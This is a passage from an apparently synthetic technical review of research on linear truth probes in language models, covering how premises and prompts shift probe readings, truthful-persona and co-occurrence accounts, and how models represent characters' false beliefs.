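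$$E_1 = \frac{\lvert \tilde p - p_0\rvert}{\lvert PE\rvert}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{\lvert p' - p_0\rvert}{\lvert PE\rvert}$$

$$E_3 = \max\left\{\frac{p_- - p_0}{PE},\, 0\right\}, \qquad E_4 = \frac{\lvert p_- - p_+\rvert}{\lvert PE\rvert}$$

The errors E1 and E2 measure how far a string of nonsense and an unrelated fact, respectively, move the probe's reading. Neither should move it. An E1 of 1 means that nonsense moves the reading as far as the real premise does.

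E3 and E4 correspond to two opposite ways of handling a denied premise. For example, the prompt might say that the statement "New York is in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect. If the model relies on the prompt, the denied premise should give no support to "December", or even count against it, so the probe's reading should be no higher than with no premise. E3 measures how far the reading rises above that level. The model could instead rely on having learned that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and give "December" the same support as if the word "incorrect" were absent. E4 measures how far the reading departs from the one expected in that case.

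No probe can score zero on both. The table shows this for an entailed hypothesis, using invented readings of 0.5 without the premise and 0.8 with the premise marked correct, which give a premise effect of 0.3.

| Reading after the denied premise | E3 | E4 | What this would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | the denial has no effect |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | a mixture |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | the denial removes the support |
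| 0.3 | 0 | 1.67 | the denial counts against the hypothesis |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.33 | the denial gives more support than the affirmation |

The two errors add up to at least 1. A high E4 need not be a fault, because a probe will show one if the model accepts what the prompt states. The result in the last row is wrong whether or not a high E4 counts as a fault.

### How far the premises moved the probes

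The table gives results for the logistic-regression probes on Llama 2 7B, each at its most accurate layer. Each reading is an average over many hypotheses, and the average with no premise is about 0.50 in every row.

| Dataset, and prompts the probe was fitted on | Entailed, premise correct | Entailed, premise incorrect | Contradicted, premise incorrect | Contradicted, premise correct | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
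|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, no premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| SNLI, no premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

Probes trained without premises still responded to them. On EntailmentBank, such a probe scored entailed answers 0.78 when the prompt called the premises correct and 0.59 when it called them incorrect. Only that word differs between the prompts, so the probe must be responding to something the prompt asserts. Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where a probe ignored the premises but still did better than chance, since the model's answer to the question without premises might be found there. There didn't seem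 to be such a layer.

On EntailmentBank, the probes mostly fit the face-value account. Calling the premises incorrect took the readings most of the way back to 0.50, and E3 is small. On SNLI, however, marking the description of the photograph as incorrect lowered the reading of the probe fitted with premises only from 0.90 to 0.81 for entailed hypotheses, which gives a low E4. The model cannot have its own view of a photograph it has never seen, so the low E4 can't mean that it relies on its own view of the premise, as the definitions above would suggest. A better explanation may be that denying a detailed description is weak evidence against any one part of it. If "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect, there may have been three children in the water, and it would still be true that they were wet. It's also possible that the probe responds to the overlap in subject matter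 between the two sentences and that the word "incorrect" has little effect on it. These averages can't separate the two explanations.

SNLI also has a known flaw. The hypothesis alone often reveals whether the pair is an entailment or a contradiction. The new variant of CCS, fitted without premises, was right 63% of the time on SNLI even though the premises hardly changed its readings. Logistic regression fitted without premises gave entailed hypotheses a higher reading after a denied premise (0.71) than after an affirmed one (0.67), as in the last row of the invented example. Schouten and colleagues attribute logistic regression's odd behaviour to the flaw in SNLI.

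### Nonsense and unrelated premises

The high values of E1 and E2 are the more worrying result. For example, one prompt contains the claim that the statement "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" is correct, followed by an answer about visibility in fog. For probes fitted without premises, nonsense like this and unrelated facts each moved the reading about as far as the real premises did. Fitting on prompts with premises reduced both errors to between 0.5 and 0.75 in the table, which is still large because both should be zero.

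Using a larger model did not reliably reduce these errors. On Llama 2 13B, logistic regression fitted on EntailmentBank without premises had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45, so nonsense shifted the probe's reading nearly twice as far as the relevant facts did. When the training prompts included premises, the errors were 0.54 and 0.48, about the same as on the smaller model.

These ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat. The premise effect is in the denominator, and it is smaller for the probes fitted without premises, so the same disturbance gives a larger ratio. Any additional sentence may also change the score from a probe fitted only on short prompts, because the activations are unlike those it was fitted on. But someone who reads a probe's output during a real conversation faces the same difficulty. If the score for a statement drops after a new paragraph, the paragraph could have given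 the model a reason to doubt the statement, or the score could have dropped only because text was added.

### Instruction tuning

Schouten and colleagues compared the balance of E3 and E4 errors in OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning, using probes fitted on EntailmentBank without premises. In the later layers, the balance shifted further towards E4 errors after tuning, so the probes' readings depended more on whether the prompt called the premise correct. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own evaluation.

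This would make sense, since people who write to a chat model want it to accept what they say about their own files and plans. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was harder to distract than the other models when the prompt mentioned Alice's opinion of a film. That finding may not conflict with this one, because Alice's opinion was irrelevant to the review's sentiment, while the premises here bear on the hypothesis. Instruction tuning might teach a model both to use relevant claims and to ignore irrelevant ones. The OLMo evidence comes from one pair of models, so this remains a guess.

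### Changing the premise inside the model

The premise and the hypothesis might each have a position along the truth direction without the premise's position affecting the hypothesis's. To test this, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations while keeping the text the same. They took EntailmentBank prompts with the premises marked correct and, in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it toward the false end of the truth direction. The size of the shift was the distance between the average true and the average false activation. They then measured the hypothesis's position along the same direction.

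The readings for entailed hypotheses fell and those for contradicted ones rose. This is the best part of the evidence, because both would have moved the same way if the model had merely copied the pushed vector forward to the later tokens. The model seems to place the hypothesis along the direction using both the premise's position and the relation between the two sentences.

The largest change was about ten percentage points, and the logistic-regression direction had less effect than the mass-mean direction or the new CCS variant's. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowered the mass-mean reading for entailed hypotheses by 28 points, from 0.86 to 0.58, at layer 17 of the same model. The two numbers may not come from the same layer or fit, but they suggest that the truth direction carries only part of the premise's influence. Schouten and colleagues accordingly describe it as one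 of the causal mediators.

### Passages, summaries and wrong examples

A prompt may contain a whole document rather than one labelled premise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes fitted on plain factual statements still work on such prompts. The probes read layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and were tested on three datasets. SciQ has science questions with supporting passages, and the researchers paired each of 1,000 questions with the right answer and with a wrong one. BoolQ has yes-no questions about a passage. For XSum, the probe had to tell a true summary of a news article from a false one.

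The probes generalised to all three, and most of them did better when the prompt also listed the possible answers or included worked examples. A probe trained on sentences about cities and chemical elements gave useful scores for claims whose support was in the prompt, which is encouraging for anyone trying to catch a model misreporting a document.

This does not show what the probe would do if the document were wrong. A science passage that supports the right answer agrees with what the model learned in training, so the test can't separate the passage's claim from the model's own knowledge. The news summaries come closer to separating them, because a model is unlikely to know the details of a particular local story. But the true summaries were written by people and came from XSum, while the false ones came from a set of annotated errors by summarising systems, so the probe's score could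 partly reflect how natural the text is.

Another test in the same paper used exam questions from 57 subjects, preceded by five worked examples. In one version all five examples had right answers, and in the other the last three had wrong answers. The probes did almost equally well in both versions. The paper concludes that the probes' readings reflect the truth of the final question and answer, with the earlier examples serving as context.

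The wrong examples were about other questions, so they set a pattern but made no claim about the item that the probe scored. This may explain why the result looks like the opposite of what Schouten and colleagues found. It agrees with the result from von Klinski and colleagues, whose probe favoured the true answer although the worked examples and the scoring rule pointed to a false one. The choice of layer may matter as well. The paper cites earlier work in which a model's early layers were insensitive to false demonstrations, and layer 12 of 32 is still fairly early.

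### Asking whether the statement is correct

A prompt can also change a probe's reading without asserting anything. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They fitted a separate probe for each prompt format at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated this on three other small models.

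Cosine similarity between the two truth directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For simple facts about cities, including negated ones and pairs joined with "and", the directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles. For arithmetic and for statements that require counting, they became more alike in the last layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so including the instruction changes the direction more than rewording it does.

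Directions at right angles may still sort statements in the same way, as in the dispute about Roger's twenty probes, so it is more useful to apply the probe fitted on bare statements to the prompts that ask the question. In this test, probes for arithmetic got somewhat worse but kept working. Probes for simple city statements and their negations failed sharply at particular layers, and probes for counting were much worse throughout.

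Asking the question also improved some kinds of transfer. The table gives the average AUROC at layer 25 for probes fitted on equations and tested on the three kinds of city statement.

| Probe fitted on | Bare statements | Prompts that ask about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with one operation | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Equations with two operations | weak | 0.96 |

Two explanations seem possible. The question may get the model to work out whether the statement is correct at the point where the probe reads, which would make the truth signal cleaner and more general. Or the shared signal may be the coming "Yes" or "No", which is the same for a correct sum as for a correct fact. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes' readings with the models' answers, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. If the second is, the probe could follow the instructed answer instead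 of the truth when the model is told to answer falsely.

They did rule out a simpler explanation, that the activations over the final tokens differed only because one prompt ended in a full stop and the other in a colon. When they ended both prompts with a full stop, the results were consistent with the original ones in the layers where truth directions emerge.

Anyone who fits a probe on bare statements and then uses it on a chat model is using it under different conditions from those it was fitted in, even if the user never says anything false. Laurito and colleagues' labelled probe stayed accurate under three different instructions, but they fitted it separately for each one. Poulis and colleagues tested whether one direction works for several.

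### How context turns a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure directly how added context changes the geometry. For each statement, they wrote one prompt that told the model to support it and one that told it to refute it, each with and without a relevant passage. They labelled one answer true and the other false according to the facts, then subtracted the false answer's activation from the true answer's to get a truth vector for that statement. They compared the vectors with and without the passage in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

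The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and closer in the middle layers, though they never coincided. In the later layers the angle between them stayed about the same or grew again, depending on the data. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed, and on three of the four models the angle for the contradicting passages kept growing in the late layers. Passages also tended to lengthen the vector, which Adarsh and colleagues interpret as a wider separation between true and false.

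But it is doubtful that these vectors represent truth. Write $a^{s}$ and $a^{r}$ for the activations under the instructions to support and to refute, and let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The truth vector is then $v = t\,(a^{s} - a^{r})$. The label $t$ is the same with and without the passage, so in the comparison it cancels:

$$v_{\text{with}} \cdot v_{\text{without}} = t^2\,(a^{s}_{\text{with}} - a^{r}_{\text{with}}) \cdot (a^{s}_{\text{without}} - a^{r}_{\text{without}})$$

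Since $t^2 = 1$, the angle and length would be the same if every true statement had been labelled false. These experiments measure how a passage changes the model's representation of the choice between supporting and refuting. The change is larger for contradicting passages, which indicates that the model detects the conflict but doesn't show that these passages move its representation of the facts.

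### Speakers who are usually right

A truth direction may respond to context because a language model is trained to predict what a document will contain next, and some writers' documents contain more falsehoods than others. This task does not evidently require the model to mark statements as true or false.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) treats the training text as the output of many sources, such as a news organisation, an encyclopaedia or a conspiracy site, each with its own beliefs and style. No source is right about everything, but sources that are usually right share features, such as a formal tone or agreement on certain facts. The paper calls a cluster of such sources a truthful persona. It hypothesises that a model infers from the context which cluster the writer belongs to, represents that in its activations and continues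 the text accordingly. On this hypothesis, the model connects truth in one field to truth in another because the same kinds of writers tend to get both right.

For their first piece of evidence, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and trained probes on its activations over the question alone to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probes, at layer 17, reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%. Probes on the fixed instruction before the question did no better than guessing, and the score rose as the model read more of the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model detects the question's style or a false assumption built into it.

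The evidence is modest, because a score of 65% leaves a lot unexplained and some questions may be harder than others in a way that a probe can detect. The probe did beat guessing within five of the six largest categories, which suggests that it was not merely recognising topics on which Alpaca does badly. Unlike a truth probe, it predicts whether the model is about to answer truthfully.

Fine-tuning gives a stronger result. The researchers trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. They did the same with untruthful answers. As controls, they fine-tuned it on ordinary question sets that don't involve common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of answers judged truthful by a model trained for that purpose and by the researchers. It also gives the percentage the researchers judged truthful on a separate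 set of 83 misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, judged by model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | Other misconceptions, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model answer questions about weather and climate, so the improvement suggests that training switched on a general tendency to answer truthfully. Fine-tuning on a quarter as much data worked as well. But the model could also have learned regularities specific to TruthfulQA. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right reply, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On the separate set, the gain from training on truthful answers was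 only about five points, well within the margin of error. The fall after training on untruthful answers was much larger, so the evidence for a general untruthful tendency is stronger than the evidence for a general truthful one.

### An arithmetic world with and without a truthful persona

Joshi and colleagues made their own training text to test whether its structure matters. Each line names an agent and gives an equation with an invented operator, which has a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator might truly mean addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, while an agent with the false belief subtracts and writes 1. The researchers trained small four-layer models from scratch on these lines.

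In one version of the data, agents A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and agents C and D at most 20%. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so none was generally reliable. The researchers fitted a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model's next answer would be truthful, then tested it on the rest. The probes did better when the data contained generally reliable agents, and their results varied more when it did not.

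A related experiment tested how the model would answer for an agent on an operator it had never seen that agent use. When the data included reliable agents, the model answered correctly on the fourth operator for an agent who had been right about the other three, and incorrectly for one who had been wrong about them. When the data had no reliable agents, the model extrapolated from the most similar agent. It then answered incorrectly for the agent with the best record, because the agent most similar to that one had a false belief about the fourth operator.

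In the last layer, just before the answer, one probe recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the agent, and another recovered the false answer with 79% to 96%. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation reached less than 50%. So the small model computes both answers and then selects one to suit the speaker. The quirky models were similar, since their middle layers contained information about both characters' answers.

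The arithmetic world favors the hypothesis more than real text would. Each line names its agent, whereas a model of internet text has to infer who is speaking. The true and false answers are equally easy to compute, and the reliable agents agree on nearly everything.

### True sentences next to true sentences

The truth direction in the toy model by Ravfogel and colleagues requires only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. It doesn't require recognisable speakers or styles.

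Each training example in their model has four tokens, a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are right. Otherwise both are random. A model that has learned the facts still has to decide how confidently to predict the last token, and the first pair tells it. Suppose there are very many possible attributes. A model that does not use the first pair pays an extra penalty of $-\log \rho$ on right examples and $-\log(1-\rho)$ on random ones, compared with a model that does. On average this comes to

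$$-\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

Noticing whether the first pair is true lowers the prediction loss by one bit per example at $\rho = 0.5$, which is the maximum, but by only about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. The incentive to track truth exists whenever some of the text is false, but it is weak if falsehoods are rare.

The one-layer model detects a false pair by cancellation. When it processes a pair, it adds the attribute it remembers for the subject and the subject it remembers for the attribute, and it subtracts the two tokens it actually saw. For "France, Paris", this gives

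$$-\text{France} + \text{France} + \text{Paris} - \text{Paris} = 0$$

and for "France, Rome" it gives

$$-\text{France} + \text{Italy} + \text{Paris} - \text{Rome}$$

which leaves four components that don't cancel. (The equations assume equal weights for all the terms. With unequal weights the true pair leaves a small remainder.) The remainder is therefore longer after a false pair. No flat boundary can separate true from false at this stage, because the remainders for false pairs point in all directions around the true ones. But the next step in the model divides the whole activation by its length. After a true pair the length is small, so everything else in the activation comes out larger, including the model's prediction for the next attribute. The division sharpens the prediction after true pairs, and it also makes the true and false cases linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove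 that without it there is no linear truth direction in this model.

The two phases of learning happen far apart in training. In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true examples, the model had memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and it then gave the memorised answer with near certainty even after a false pair. The linear separation appeared only after about 7,500 batches, at about the same time as the model became less confident after false pairs. The separation came later when falsehoods were rarer, and it never appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the model's parameters on data with no falsehoods.

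### Checks outside the toy model

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small but otherwise standard models with two to nine layers on English sentences about facts such as where people work. They joined the sentences in pairs that were either both true or both false. The same two phases appeared, so the mechanism does not depend on a one-layer architecture. However, the researchers had built the co-occurrence of sentences with the same truth value into the data.

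Whether false assertions cluster in natural text is less certain. In a set of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked whether each event mentioned had certainly happened or certainly not happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were labeled "certainly false", and two such mentions appeared together in an article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record how the text presents an event, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a "certainly false" event and no false statement. The result shows that denied events cluster in articles, but it doesn't establish that false assertions do.

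In another test, Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, completed a sentence about the language somebody speaks after two true or two false sentences of the same kind about other people. The false sentences made the right completion about 4.5 times less likely. The co-occurrence account predicts this, but an account in which the model only combines relevant information does not, because the earlier sentences have no logical bearing on the final one. Another explanation is that the model imitates the wrong answers in its context, as UnifiedQA seemed to do after the misleading prefix, without representing truth at all.

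An intervention partly addresses that objection. Adding a multiple of the mass-mean direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the right completion, even after false sentences, so the truth direction can influence how strongly the model favours the answer it has memorised. The experiment doesn't establish that false sentences lower this probability by shifting activations the opposite way along that direction. Testing this would require measuring the activations along the direction at the same tokens with and without the false sentences, and checking whether the shift predicts the drop in probability.

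## Characters' beliefs and the facts of a story inside the model

A prompt can state a fact and also describe someone who does not know it. Alice's opinions of films were random and Bob's mistakes followed a fixed rule, but a character in a story can hold a false belief for an ordinary reason, such as having been in another room. Researchers can use such a story to test whether a model represents the character's belief separately from what happened in the story, and which of the two a probe detects.

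### Noor and the milk pitcher

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, including beliefs one knows to be wrong. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories from BigToM, a dataset of short stories that follow fixed templates. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The story ends with Noor seeing the swap in one version and not seeing it in the other. A line such as "Belief: The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows the story.

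Zhu and colleagues gave each text two labels, one for whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view and one for whether it is true from that of an all-knowing reader, whom they call the oracle.

| Does Noor see the swap? | The pitcher contains… | True for Noor | True for the all-knowing reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
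| no | oat milk | yes | no |

The two labels agree in half the cases, so a probe that had learned one would match the other only half the time. This avoids the ambiguity of Alice's prompts in the quirky models, where the labels coincided.

The probes read the outputs of Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the components of a layer that let the activation at one token draw on information from earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each head's output at the last token of the statement, and averaged their results for the best heads over 100 random splits of the data. The best head reached 97.8% accuracy on the reader's label and 78.3% on Noor's. Many heads did well on the reader's label, but most were no better than chance on Noor's, and the ten best for Noor's were all in layer 10. Other probes predicted both labels at once by choosing among the four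 combinations. The best of these was right 79.0% of the time, close to the 77% expected from multiplying the two separate accuracies ($0.978 \times 0.783 \approx 0.77$). The results were similar on DeepSeek-7B-Chat and on stories from another dataset.

When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral what the character believed, it was right in 95% of the stories where the character saw the change but only 33% of those where the character missed it. In most of the stories where the character missed the change, Mistral gave the actual state of affairs. The best probe for the character's belief did much better on stories of this kind, with 76% accuracy.

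It is less clear what that probe detects. The statement is true for Noor if it names the new milk and she saw the swap, or if it names the old milk and she did not see it. Her label therefore combines two simple facts, just as truth in the game with allies and rivals combined the prescribed answer with the user's role. Marks found that a probe can often read such a combination even where the model has no evident use for it. So the 78% result shows that the activations contain the information needed to work out Noor's view, but showing that the model uses that information takes an intervention.

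### What "self" means in these experiments

The "self" in Zhu and colleagues' title is the omniscient reader. They describe the heads that do well on the reader's label as reflecting the model's own belief, based on the full information provided. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), repeats this interpretation, saying that the models can appreciate that somebody else's belief differs from their own as omniscient readers of the test.

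The reader's label depends only on the story. No model learned in training what is in Noor's pitcher, and the label would be different if the coworker had used soya milk. In this report's terms, the label is the truth of an asserted claim, not the model's own knowledge, because a question about the pitcher has no answer without the story. The same was true of the photographs in Schouten and colleagues' prompts.

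To separate the model's own knowledge from the story's facts, researchers would need stories that contradict what the model learned in training. Suppose a story says that engineers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome overnight while Lena slept. Lena still believes the tower is in Paris, but in the story it is in Rome, and the answer without the story is Paris. In a second story, the tower stays in Paris, but Lena believes a hoax that it was moved to Rome. Together, the two stories would distinguish Lena's belief, the story's facts and the model's own knowledge. BigToM's stories can only separate the character's belief from the story's facts, because the model has no knowledge from training about their invented pitchers and mango trees.

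### Model size, tuning and wording

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing with the same kind of stories, but used the full activation at the last token instead of the output of individual attention heads. They tested 12 models, six from the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters) and six from the Llama-2 family (7 to 70 billion).

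Probes read the story's facts easily in every model, often from the first layers, and reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest Pythia model. The character's view appeared only in the middle layers, where probes read it with about 80% accuracy in Llama-2 13B and about 60% in Pythia 12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this gap to Llama-2's training on nearly seven times as much text. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points on Llama-2 7B and up to 26 on Pythia 6.9B, but made little difference at 70 billion parameters.

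They also changed the prompts in four ways that don't affect the correct label. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or a second statement from another story, generally made the probes less accurate on the character's belief. Saying explicitly that the statement referred to the end of the story did not help, though they had expected it to. Only stating the character's initial belief ("Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk") made the probes more accurate. Accuracy on the story's facts hardly changed, falling to around 95% at worst.

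Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent the omniscient perspective robustly but other people's beliefs in a brittle way. The labels may explain part of that difference. In both versions of each story, the statement describing the changed state is true, so the reader's label doesn't depend on whether the character noticed the change. In many of BigToM's stories, the change is for the worse, as when a monkey eats the ripe mangoes, a wave damages the coral, or a cold night wilts the flowers. A probe could therefore do well on the reader's label by recognising statements in which something has gone wrong, without using the story. That would fit the 95% result from a model with only 70 million parameters. This shortcut doesn't work for the character's label, because the same statement is labelled true in one version and false in the other.

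Two controls support the finding that the character's view can be read from the model's activations. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the original probes weren't simply memorising the data, and probes restricted to a few principal components kept most of their accuracy. Neither control addresses the shortcut in the reader's label. Fitting a probe to the statements without their stories would show how much of the accuracy comes from that shortcut.

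### Steering the answers

To find out whether the models use these representations, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of 16 informative heads along various directions while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. The table shows the percentage of right answers. "Both" counts the stories where the model got both versions right.

| Push | Mistral, character saw | Mistral, character did not see | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, character saw | DeepSeek, character did not see | DeepSeek, both |
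|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| away from "true for the reader" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering along the direction for the character's view had almost no effect on its own. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the representation of the story's facts outweighs that of the character's view. Steering along the direction in the last row, which comes from the probe that predicted both labels at once, doubled Mistral's accuracy on the stories where the character missed the event.

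This push favours answers that differ from reality, which are wrong when the character saw what happened. If it made a model better at working out the character's view, the model's score on the "both" measure should rise, because that measure requires the answer to change with what the character saw. Mistral's score rose from 31% to 58%. DeepSeek's went from 37% to 38%, so the push mostly replaced its errors on one version of a story with errors on the other. Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction to two other tasks, predicting what a character would do and inferring a belief from an action. On Mistral this helped with characters who had missed the event, but accuracy on inferring beliefs fell from 91% to 73% for those who had seen it.

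Bortoletto and colleagues had better results with a simpler vector, the average difference between a model's activations on right and wrong completions of the belief task. Adding it to the full activation raised the "both" score of the chat-tuned Llama-2 13B from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% for an intervention like Zhu and colleagues'. It helped with characters who saw the event and with those who missed it, so it did not simply push answers away from the facts of the story. It also improved answers on control stories, in which nothing relevant changes. The vector is useful for correcting answers, but it is weaker evidence of a direction specific to other people's beliefs, because it might favour right answers in general. On the chat-tuned Llama-2 7B, the "both" score rose by only two points.

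### Looking back at what a character saw

Probes and steering vectors can show that a model represents some information, and sometimes that this information affects its output, but they don't show how the model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their stories have two characters who each act on an object. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The containers are opaque, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" where a character could not know.

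Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second in the story. Carla and the cup both came second, and their IDs are also stored in the activation at "coffee", next to that word's own ID. Once Carla and the cup have appeared in the question, copies of their IDs reach the last token. An attention head can then match these copies with the ones at "coffee" and retrieve the drink's ID. A second match uses that ID to retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each matching step a lookback.

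Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations between stories. In a paired story, the characters appear in reverse order and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea", which comes first. They copied the activation at the last token of the paired prompt into the original run.

- Swapping after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". By then the activation contains the word itself.
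- Swapping at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is right in neither story. The activation must have contained something like "the drink that came first", which in the original story is the beer.

The ordering-ID account predicts "beer", which is hard to explain if those layers already contain the answer. Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment on 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the account may not explain the model's errors.

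If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses an extra lookback. It forms an ID for the sentence about who can see whom, and uses that ID at later tokens to retrieve information about the character being watched. Swapping in activations from a story where the characters could see each other changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. At layers 10 to 23, swapping the activations at the visibility sentence was enough, and after layer 31, swapping those at the question and answer tokens was enough. Between those ranges, neither swap worked alone but both together did, as one would expect if the model was matching two copies of an ID there. It is less certain exactly what the lookback retrieves, because the stories have only two characters.

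Prakash and colleagues give a plausible reason for a model to work like this. A model processes text from left to right, so it can't use a later question while processing the story. Storing addresses beside the facts therefore takes less computation than working out every character's view of every object in advance. If so, the model may not yet have computed Carla's belief when a probe is applied in the middle of the story.

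### A slot for the value and a router for the viewpoint

Steele, Wen and Han studied where a model separates a character's belief from the facts in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026). A typical prompt has two sentences in random order, one saying that Anna believes the cup is blue and the other that it is in fact red. The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Models with 7 billion or more parameters usually kept the colours apart, though some needed a few worked examples first.

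The main tool was again a swap, but of a small part of an activation instead of the whole. Take an activation $x$ from a prompt whose answer is blue and $x_{\text{donor}}$ from one whose answer is red. Let $R$ be a matrix with a few columns (eight, in one set of experiments) at right angles to each other and of length 1. The swap replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + RR^\top (x_{\text{donor}} - x)$$

This copies the donor's component in the small subspace spanned by $R$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. Steele and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and search for the $R$ that best changes the answer to the donor's colour. If the answer changes from blue to red on new prompts, that subspace controls the colour. They use the term "value slot" for the subspace at the token that carries the colour.

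They then trained $R$ only on questions about Anna's belief and tested it on questions about reality, and also did the reverse. They measured transfer, which is the subspace's effect on the other kind of question as a share of its effect on the kind it was trained on.

| Model | Transfer between belief and reality questions | Largest effect of a router on the wrong kind of question |
|---|---|---|
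| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Steele and colleagues summarise the transfer as 89% to 95%, though OLMo-2 falls slightly below that range. The subspace that encodes "blue" as Anna's belief is nearly the same as the one that would encode it as a fact. With materials instead of colours, the transfer on the 14-billion-parameter model was 0.94.

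Steele and colleagues found that a component at the end of the question, which they call the router, determines whether the model reports a belief or a fact. They took the activation at the last token of a different prompt, such as one in which Carol believes that a hat is green, and swapped part of it into the end of "The cup is". Without the swap, the model usually completes this with red, the cup's real colour. With it, the model answered blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than green, in every test case. The swapped part therefore determined whose view the model reported but did not carry a colour. Swapping in the corresponding component from a prompt about reality made the model answer belief questions with the facts.

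The belief router and the reality router are different subspaces, and each has little effect on the other's task, as the last column of the table shows. Even their closest directions are 74 to 79 degrees apart (cosines of 0.19 to 0.28). Removing a router from a normal run also destroyed the corresponding ability. On OLMo-2, accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero without the belief router, and accuracy on questions of fact fell from 100% to 2% without the reality router. The removal test matters because a search can find a subspace that changes the answer when swapped but that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

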